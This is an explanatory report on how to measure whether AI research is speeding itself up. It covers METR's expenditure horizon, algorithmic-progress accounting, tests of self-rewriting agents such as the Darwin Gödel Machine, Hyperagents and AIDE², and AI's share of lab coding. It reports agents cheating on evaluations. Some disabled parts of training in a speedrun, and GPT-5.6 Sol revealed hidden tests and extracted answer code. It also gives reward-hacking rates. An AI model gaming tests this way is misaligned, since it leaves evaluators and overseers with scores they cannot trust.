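Comparing AI with people at equal cost gets closer to that. METR proposed a way to do this in July 2026, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as people would with the same money. A technical note by METR (2026) defines it as

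$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

where $s_A(x)$ is the score an agent reaches by spending $x$, and $s_H(x)$ is the score people reach. The definition suits the pattern in the apple-picking model, where agents make quick, cheap progress and then stall. With a small budget the agent is the better buy, and with a large one people are.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Agents then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained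 about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

That is tiny compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort behind the whole contest. But it rose from zero in only a few model generations, and METR did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5. The agents also worked alone. People working with agents might do better than either would alone, but METR's earlier studies sometimes found that they did worse than people without AI. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to measure the same curves on real training problems for people, agents and the two together.

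An expenditure horizon can rise without compounding because running the agent gets cheaper. The rise can also be limited to problems like the speedrun, where timing each version shows which is better. If the horizon stayed at a few thousand dollars through several generations of otherwise better models, that would be fairly good evidence against compounding, at least for agents working by themselves.

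The measure stops working once agents outscore people at every budget, because the two curves then never cross. It is also unstable when the curves have similar slopes, since a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching one fixed score instead. If people need $10,000 to reach it and an agent needs $500, people cost 20 times as much, and that ratio can keep rising after the agent has overtaken them.

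Anyone with the money and access to the models can run comparisons like these, but it is hard to get a score that measures what it seems to measure. In the speedrun, some agents turned off parts of the training just before the end. In another evaluation, of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model had put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. Researchers can reject such runs if they notice them, but a self-improvement loop that didn't filter them out would select for more of this behavior.

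### Progress with the inputs held fixed

A direct measure of research output is the rate of algorithmic progress, or how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given score. Outsiders can estimate it from published models. The laboratories could estimate it much more accurately, since they know how much compute they used. To test for compounding, though, the measurement has to distinguish between progress from better research and progress from doing more research.

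No leading laboratory is going to freeze its staff and chips for a few years to find out. The alternative is to measure how fast they grow and correct for it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as

$$g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K$$

where $L$ is human researchers, $E$ is experimental compute and $K$ is inference compute used for research. Each $g$ is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and each $S$ is that input's share of research spending. An input counts for more if the laboratory spends more on it, on the assumption that the laboratory spends its money sensibly.

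Cunningham and colleagues ask the laboratories for their spending shares because the formula depends on them. They found no data on the share that goes to research inference. In an invented example, a laboratory's staff doubles in a year, its experimental compute triples and its research inference grows 100-fold. If these make up 40%, 59% and 1% of spending, research effort grows about 2.6-fold. If they make up 40%, 50% and 10%, it grows about 3.6-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples over the same year, the returns to research are the logarithm of that growth divided by the logarithm of the growth in research effort, or about 1.13 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a fully automated loop only because the share spent on research inference differs, and no laboratory publishes that share.

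The group also asks for figures on training compute since 2024, because outsiders can't estimate recent efficiency growth well without them. It wants staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and junior people from senior ones. It suggests giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute to find out how far researchers can make up for scarce chips. That would be expensive, so it offers two cheaper options. One is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers thought extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips, that would support the view that experiments are the bottleneck, but this evidence would be only as reliable as the managers' guesses.

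Efficiency can grow faster for reasons other than a feedback loop. A laboratory may make one big discovery, adopt a rival's published method, buy better data, or train larger models, where some methods save more compute. Chan and colleagues add that a falling cost for the same score doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising.

If efficiency growth, corrected for people and chips, was flat or falling while AI did more of the research, that would be strong evidence against compounding. This would be true regardless of how much code the AI wrote or how productive the staff felt.

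### Whether each cycle shortens the next

The strongest sign of compounding would be a series of research cycles, each of which shortened the next. A cycle is the time it takes to make a fixed improvement, such as halving the compute needed to reach a given score. The time between product releases is an unreliable measure, because a company can release a product early to get ahead of a competitor.

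Suppose that, with staff and chips constant, successive cycles take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. Each is a third shorter than the one before, so progress keeps speeding up. If they instead take 12, 6, 5, 4.8 and 4.8 months, the first saving is larger, but the savings soon stop and progress settles at a faster, steady rate. The proportion saved is the important measure, because the number of months saved shrinks even in the accelerating series, from 4 to 2.7 to 1.8. If the percentage saved grew with each cycle, progress would accelerate even more sharply than the simple growth model requires.

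Tracking whether development cycles keep getting shorter rules out more alternative explanations than the other measurements do, because a high share of AI-written code or a single leap in efficiency can't produce a long run of shorter and shorter cycles. Adding people and chips can, so the measurement still has to be corrected for both. If cycle times level off or lengthen after that correction, that would be direct evidence against compounding.

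Only the laboratories could collect the data properly. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so public release dates lag behind first use. The larger problem is that the evidence takes a long time to arrive. In the accelerating series, the first three cycles take about 25 months and the next three about seven and a half, so once there were three cycles to compare, little time would be left to discuss them.

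### Testing an improver directly

Part of the question can be answered sooner, by experiment. The cycle times of a whole laboratory mix many causes together, but a researcher can take two versions of an improver, meaning whatever proposes and selects the changes, and test which is better at improving something else. The test would go roughly like this:

1. Freeze the old improver and the new one, and run both on the same language model.
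2. Give each a fresh copy of the same third system, which neither of them has worked on.
3. Give both the same budget, including the cost of experiments, and tell them in advance how much they have to spend.
4. Score the two improved systems on tasks that neither improver has seen, with an evaluator that neither can change.
5. Repeat the whole procedure many times and compare the average gains.

Both improvers use the same language model because a better model would make almost any improver look better. They work on the third system so that both have the same starting point. If each worked on itself, the new one would start from a higher score and might have less left to gain. Telling both the budget makes the comparison fair, because the best plan depends on the budget.

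Suppose the third system starts with a score of 40. The old improver raises it by an average of 6 points, to 46, and the new one by 9, to 49. That would be evidence of a meta-level improvement. But if individual runs typically vary by about 4 points, the researchers would need around 15 runs of each improver before the difference was even twice its standard error. The agent-rewriting system AIDE² ran into this problem because repeat runs were so expensive.

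A university group could measure compounding in agents that improve small programs. To test a new model instead of a new harness (the code and tools around the model), the group would swap the model and keep the harness the same. At the scale of a frontier laboratory, checking one improvement may require a large training run, so only the laboratory could afford the measurement.

If the new improver did no better than the old one, then whatever had made it score higher on ordinary tasks had not made it better at AI research, which would count against compounding in the system under test. A better result from the new improver would be less conclusive. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to RSI, uses the word "ignition" for a new version that is better than the old at producing the next improvement, but that seems too strong a word for one successful test. If successive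 improvers achieved gains of 6, 9, 10 and 10.2 points on the same third system, each would beat its predecessor, but the margin would shrink from 3 points to 1 and then to 0.2. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations, and also check that better improvers didn't take more and more resources to find.

### The laboratories' own yardsticks

Nearly all of these measurements depend on information that companies choose to release, which Toner and colleagues describe as patchy. They want better data but doubt it would end the disagreement, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works. The UK AI Security Institute's November 2026 primer says governments and the public have a practical reason to keep track, because research could speed up faster than anyone can measure the new capabilities,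 assess the risks or test safety measures. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators the kind of access that its own risk assessment teams have.

The results companies have published so far are hard to interpret. OpenAI introduced an RSI Index with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, on which GPT-5.5 scores 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 57.9%. According to Huxiu, it covers work such as debugging research systems, speeding up programs that run on AI chips, conducting machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the score can't be read as the share of tasks a model passes, or as a measure of how close OpenAI is to RSI. If the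 index were a plain average of four tests, a gain of about 65 points on just one of them would explain the whole increase.

The OpenRSI Index, an unrelated project still in preview, is more open. It starts agents from the human recipe in a public project for developing AI models and scores them by how far they improve on it, with fixed checks on the results. Some of its sample tasks take around 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for a single run, so few people will be able to repeat them. Both indexes measure how well an AI does research on AI, but neither compares an old improver with a new one.

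OpenAI also aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and reports that it has met the goal. Meeting this goal doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive, and OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. Owen takes up the broader question in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answers no, based on early evidence from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval.

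The companies' safety policies contain more formal thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This threshold measures how much the model helps researchers, so a model could reach it and the loop could still fade. The next category, "Critical", includes a threshold for speed, which is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That threshold is much higher, but progress could meet it by speeding up fivefold and then staying at that rate.

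In October 2024, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with growth in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic estimated that the two together had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and it would count two years of that growth in one year, about a thousandfold, as dramatic. This threshold at least concerns the pace of progress, but a company could reach it partly by buying more chips, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration AI caused. A doubling of the pace is also hard to detect with current measurements. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

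None of these thresholds requires the rate to keep rising. That may be reasonable in a safety policy, because a laboratory that moves five times as fast is a problem for its overseers even if it stops accelerating. The companies have been less specific about their newer statistics. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has published figures on productivity, AI's role in development and human oversight without saying what value of any of them would trigger limits.

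## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own improver

Small programs are easier to study than laboratories because researchers can log every change the improver makes and test the old improver against the new one. This lets them check whether a program that rewrites its own improver ends up with a better one. They can't infer how fast a laboratory could progress, because these experiments involve only a single agent or a few parts of one model.

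### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its surroundings and its goal. One part searches for proofs while the rest works on the task. If the search proves that new code would bring higher expected utility (a numerical measure of success) than keeping the old code, the machine makes the change. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search.

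As long as the formal description is right, a rewrite never lowers expected utility. But hardly any useful change can be proved to help. For example, telling a coding agent to write tests first might improve its work, but nobody knows how to prove that it would. The result depends on how a language model with billions of adjustable numbers responds to one more sentence, and on which bugs people bring it next month. An engineer can, however, run the agent on 100 bugs with and without the instruction and count how many it fixes each time. Srikanth and colleagues note that proofs of benefit are generally impractical, and that the Gödel machine's successors test each rewrite instead. Unlike a proof, a test can pass a useless change by luck, and the loop will then build on it.

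Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) in 2023. It starts with a short program called the improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best one. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each new version by how well other programs did after it had worked on them. The language model and the scoring stayed fixed. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, reports that average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

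When a weak model damages the improver, the damaged improver makes the next change, so recursion can compound mistakes as well as gains. Lenat had a similar problem with Eurisko, whose edits to its own control code always produced bugs.

### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from 2025, edits a complete coding agent. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a growing archive of agents that can read and modify their own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, set out what happens in each round:

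1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model with a fixed prompt reads the parent's code and its record on a coding task, including results from tests the agent never saw. It proposes one general improvement, worded as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy on coding tasks and, if it still works, adds it to the archive.

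The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because one of them may contain an idea that pays off several rounds later. The system usually prefers parents that score well and have few children. *Hyperagents* uses a very similar rule, in which agent $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{mid})}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{mid}$ is the average score of the best three agents, and $n_i$ is its number of working children. The chance of selection is proportional to the weight. Suppose the best three average 0.45. An agent that scores 0.50 and has three children gets a weight of 0.16, while one that scores 0.40 and has none gets 0.38. The system is then more than twice as likely to try the weaker agent.

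Over 80 rounds, the DGM's score on the tasks used during the search rose from 14% to 38%. These tasks came from Polyglot, a benchmark of coding exercises in several programming languages. On the full benchmark, most of which the system had not seen, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so a good part of the gain carried over. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes another system that edited its own code, whose score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified.

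The DGM gets better at improving itself only if skill at coding tasks also helps with redesigning a coding agent. That is plausible, since both are programming. It would fail for an agent whose task was poetry, because writing better poems doesn't help with editing software. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* finds that the assumption is shaky even for coding, because an agent's benchmark score is not a good guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Its system therefore judges an agent by the scores of its descendants. For example, an agent that scores 45% and leads to descendants that score 60% is a better parent than one that scores 50% but whose descendants never pass 51%.

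### Letting the improver edit itself

The DGM could not change the prompt used to decide what to improve. Zhang and colleagues removed this fixed step in *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which writes changes to the program. Since the meta-agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself too.

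The starting version is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model. Its meta-agent has a file editor, a way to run commands, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The meta-agent also has access to earlier agents, their scores, and the number of rounds remaining. In each round, a parent from the archive produces a modified copy of itself, and the system tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it runs.

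Hyperagents could change their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls they made. They could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. In a separate set of runs, they worked on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and writing a reward function, the formula used to score a robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised by writing a reward for making a simulated four-legged robot walk forward. In the final test, they had to write one that made it lift its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

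Zhang and colleagues compared hyperagents with four alternatives, running each version five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on the final tests.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta-agent fixed at its starting version | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive, each agent replaces the last | 0 | 0.116 |
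| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with a prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents beat the version with a fixed meta-agent by a statistically significant margin, which suggests that rewriting the meta-agent helped. Their lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not significant, but the result is still useful because hyperagents didn't need anyone to write a new prompt for each field.

A coin toss would get half the paper decisions right, but the starting agent scored zero because it never gave its answers in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from producing valid answers, and a fixed meta-agent may have failed mainly because it seldom solved the formatting problem. A reviewing agent that other researchers had designed by hand scored 0.630, which is a better baseline than zero.

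The group then tested the improvers more directly. They took hyperagents from the finished runs on papers and robots, froze their meta-agents, and had them build agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The measure was the gain in test score, after 50 rounds, of the best agent each meta-agent produced:

- The starting meta-agent achieved a gain of 0.
- Meta-agents from the hand-adapted DGM also achieved a gain of 0.
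- Meta-agents from the hyperagent runs achieved a gain of 0.630.

Moving only the meta-agent to the new task gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100. So the benefit came almost entirely from the part that writes improvements. The features these meta-agents had added included a log of scores and a memory for lessons. One entry in the memory was a suggestion to combine an earlier version, which was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, with a more balanced one. According to a later entry, an attempted fix had gone too far, leaving an agent that accepted 94% of papers.

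This comes close to the direct test of an improver in the last section, and the improved improver clearly did better. But it was compared with a very simple one that had again failed to format answers correctly. The test also counted rounds rather than money, and a more elaborate meta-agent could spend more in each round.

The evidence that such gains accumulate is weaker. In another experiment, hyperagents from the earlier runs worked on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, and this time they could keep rewriting themselves. They scored 0.640, which was not significantly better than the 0.610 reached by hyperagents starting from scratch. It was also barely above the 0.630 that frozen meta-agents had reached in 50 rounds. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-designed grader scored 0.670 and a hyperagent that started from this grader reached 0.700. Experience on other tasks seems to have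 given hyperagents a head start without making their progress accelerate. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

Weco AI tested its system AIDE² against a much stronger baseline, a research agent its engineers had developed over two years. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent's tasks covered training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and building harnesses for other agents. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. This division made sense because testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing one.

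The inner agent could see a public score for each program it wrote. When its budget ran out, it chose one program to submit, and AIDE² scored that program on private data. AIDE² used the agent's average private score over all tasks to decide whether to keep a rewrite, so an agent could not succeed just by exploiting the public score.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them succeeded. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-engineered agent's 0.749. The successes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the gaps between them did not shrink. Nothing in the design would have shortened the gaps, because the outer agent stayed the same throughout. Only two rewrites succeeded in a second run, and four in a third.

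Srikanth and colleagues judge the result by three increasingly demanding standards. First-order generalisation requires that programs chosen with the public score also do well on private data from the same tasks. Second-order generalisation requires that the rewritten agents also do better on benchmarks not used to choose them. The third standard, which they call ignition, requires that a rewritten agent be better at running the whole loop than the agent that produced it.

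AIDE² met the first two. The table shows the second.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

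The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, although its lead on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error. The weather result is striking because the selection tasks included nothing similar, but it comes from one task and three runs. Most of the improvement came by step 47. The two later rewrites clearly improved the ALE-Bench score but hardly changed the other three.

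Some of the rewrites made the agent better at searching. The starting agent always worked on its best program so far, while the final one switches between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on the best program. Other rewrites saved money, so the same budget can pay for more attempts. The starting agent sent its entire history to the language model at each step, while the final agent sends a summary. This made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the four benchmarks. When the researchers replayed the final agent's runs, they found that at least one addition, a rule for avoiding programs that got a lucky high score, had never changed a choice.

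They also measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. On a type of task outside the selection set, the rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. The loop did not directly reward this reduction. The result is encouraging, but longer runs or stronger agents might not follow the same pattern.

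For the ignition test, the researchers used the agent from step 47 as the outer agent in three new runs of 50 steps. Three other runs used the human-engineered agent from the same starting point. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the rewritten agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The rewritten agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the other took about 40. That is a large difference if it is real, but results varied a lot between runs, and Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. It does suggest that eight days of automated work can produce an outer agent roughly as good as one that took engineers two years, though these engineers had also built the system that did the work.

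### Models that edit their own weights

Hyperagents and AIDE² change the code around a language model but not the model itself. In November 2026 two groups let models change their own weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training normally adjusts weights using gradients, calculations that show which way to move each weight to reduce the error. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked all gradients, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning and experiment. They call this self-rewriting.

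The model was a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. In each session it saw its own graded answers to practice mathematics problems, could read and change most of its weights with short programs, and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. In one session, it noticed that about 80% of its answers ran out of space, while 96% of the answers it did finish were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction, $u$, in which they differed. It then changed two tables of weights, $W$, in an early layer:

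$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This removes 5% of whatever the layer contributes in that direction. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

A later session did better with an even simpler change, adding 0.5 to one kind of setting in many layers at once. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and fewer answers hit the length limit. The gain probably came more from the model learning to stop in time than from better reasoning, but it is still a real improvement and needs no extra compute per answer.

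Fan and colleagues report that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, but the process is less recursive than that sounds. Every session began with the original weights, so the improved model did not make the next edit. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three, with each new edit replacing the last.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model damaged itself and withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Like STOP's results with weaker language models, this suggests that a model needs a certain level of skill before self-editing does more good than harm.

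Even the largest model had uneven judgement. When the researchers corrupted a few rows of one weight table in a copy of it, the original model repaired the table and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%. But it also changed 19 healthy tables. Repairing only the damaged table would have restored accuracy to 55%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, let the edited model make the next edit. In each generation of their system, SelfWrite, the current model proposes eight edits, each in a separate session. The system tests each edit on 500 mathematics problems that the model can't read during those sessions, with four attempts at each problem. It adopts the best edit if that edit beats the current model.

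Over five generations, accuracy on these problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points, or 24, 10, 2, 14 and 0 more correct answers out of 2,000. Since the system chose the best of eight edits on these same problems, some of the gain must be luck. On 500 other problems that were not used to choose edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers. The improvement looks real but small, and it shows no sign of accelerating. To find out whether the edited models had become better editors, someone would have to let the original model write the later edits too and compare the results.

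### Whether the improvers got better

In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "recursive gain" for cases where a revised improvement procedure produces better improvements than its predecessor under matched conditions. They observe that few systems revise the procedure at all, and fewer still demonstrate recursive gain. The table applies this standard to the systems above that researchers have built and run.

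| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | How long gains lasted | Recursive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | Language model, scoring | Several rounds with GPT-4 | Yes with GPT-4, no with weaker models |
| DGM | The coding agent's code | Language model, prompt for choosing changes, selection rule, tests | A run of 80 rounds | None when moved to mathematics grading |
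| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta-agent | Language model, selection rule, tests | Runs of 100 rounds | Yes against a minimal improver |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | Both language models, outer agent, selection rule | Seven rewrites, the last at step 85 of 99 | Inconclusive against a strong improver |
| Self-rewriting | Most of the model's weights | The editing model, tools, tests | No chain of edits | Not tested |
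| SelfWrite | Small edits to the model's weights | Tools, tests, limits on edit size | Four of five generations | Not shown |

The clearest successes were improvements on weak starting points. Hyperagents began with a meta-agent that had one line of instructions, so there were many obvious things to add, such as a memory and a record of scores. AIDE² was also compared with an agent that engineers had already improved in the obvious ways, and in that comparison its advantage disappeared or became too small to measure. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model would predict this pattern, but two systems with different tasks and budgets are weak evidence for the model.

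Of these experiments, only STOP scored successive improvers on the same task. With GPT-4 the average score rose, but that alone doesn't show whether the gains from one improver to the next were growing or shrinking. The language model also stayed fixed in every harness experiment. A laboratory would replace the model as well as the harness, and a stronger model might find improvements that the old one missed. These results are therefore better evidence about how much a loop can gain from one model than about a loop that also produces better models.

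### Whether the search is worth its cost

A self-improving system can beat its starting version and still be a poor use of money. If evolving a better harness for 100 tasks costs $1,000, the same money would pay for $10 of extra attempts at each task with the old harness. Researchers call this alternative test-time scaling, which means spending more computing power on the answers without changing the system. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that harness evolution should be compared with test-time scaling on equal budgets.

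Wang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in 2026. According to Xie's summary, automatic harness evolution did not consistently beat simple test-time scaling when both had the same feedback and inference budget, and the evolved harnesses carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent.

This doesn't contradict the AIDE² results, because Srikanth and colleagues gave the old and new agents equal budgets for each task and did not count the eight days spent finding the new agent. That is reasonable if many people will use the agent for a long time, since the search then adds almost nothing to the cost of each task. With the invented figures above, using the harness on 100,000 tasks would reduce the cost of the search from $10 to one cent per task. If the harness helps only on the tasks it evolved on, that cost can't be spread over other tasks, so the limited carry-over that Wang and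 colleagues found is the more damaging part of their result.

More search time seems to help. *Evo-Bench* (2026) gave two models 24, 36 and 48 hours to evolve harnesses, and both models' overall scores rose with each extension. On a second measure, one model's score rose steeply up to 36 hours and then levelled off, while the other's rose at a roughly steady rate. Neither result looks like acceleration, though three data points per model are too few to rule it out.

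Checking changes can use most of the computation in such a search. *The RSI Tax* (2026) counts the tokens, or pieces of text, that language models processed during self-improvement under five methods. Three of them used most of their tokens on verification: 75% for Meta-Harness, 78% for EvoSkill and 94% for RRSI. Each of these used more than 1.6 billion tokens in total, with between 0.2% and 6% going to writing the changes. ReasoningBank and SRN did no verification and used only 49 million and 1.2 million tokens, but a loop without verification has no protection against keeping a harmful change.

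Amdahl's law applies here too. If the agent could explore and write changes at no cost, the total bill would fall by only about 6% for RRSI and about 25% for Meta-Harness. An improver that only proposes changes faster or more cheaply would therefore speed up these loops very little.

An improver whose proposals succeed more often could help much more, because the system would test fewer bad ones. AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 rewrites. If twice as many had been worth keeping, it could have made the same progress with about half the testing. Its ignition test showed a hint of this kind of advantage, with the rewritten agent getting close to its final grade in about half as many steps.

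## How much of AI development laboratories have handed to AI

The self-improving programs above worked on tasks that could be scored automatically. Much of the work in a frontier laboratory can't be scored this way, and people share it with AI agents. AI now writes most of the code at some of these companies and runs many of their experiments, while people still make most decisions about what to work on. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, which have the best data but also sell the models.

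### Writing the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before it launched Claude Code in February 2025. Its leaders estimate that Claude writes 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day was steady from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as many as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without measuring their quality. An agent may write 300 lines where a person would have needed 100.

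Much of the new code probably does work that nobody would have done before. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 80%. The other 160 lines, already more than the original 100, come from people or code-generating programs, so Claude has mostly added to the old output instead of replacing it. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would be unlikely to have paid an engineer for four years of this work, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's normal work.

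Surveys can estimate productivity without counting lines of code. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. To try to exclude extra work, Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects people would have been doing anyway. It still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases.

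A randomised trial by METR in 2025 showed how large those biases can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working about 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold.

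Self-reports about Mythos Preview may be more accurate than those in the trial. The developers in the trial used much weaker tools from early 2025, and people may judge a large effect more accurately than a small one. The trial is out of date as a measure of how much AI helps, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to a newer follow-up in which developers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed some of the tasks where it helps most. As agents become more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without them, and therefore harder to measure uplift this way.

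Weak surveys are a problem in the other direction too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a different staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

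Claude has also become more reliable. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model judges the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Engineers learning which tasks to hand over could explain some of the rise, but a rise this large probably has other causes too. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. Finding it would normally have taken two or three days.

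### Running experiments for a goal that people set

Google DeepMind reported an early case of AI speeding up its own training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes an agent in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the agent makes further changes to the better ones. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in Gemini's training by 23% on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

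This feedback loop is real but weak. Gemini helped to speed up its own training, and a later Gemini can power a later AlphaEvolve. But if making the kernel 23% faster cut training time by only 1%, the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of that time, and reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and noted that each turn of the loop takes months. The saving in labour was more impressive, because the agent did in days what would have taken engineers months.

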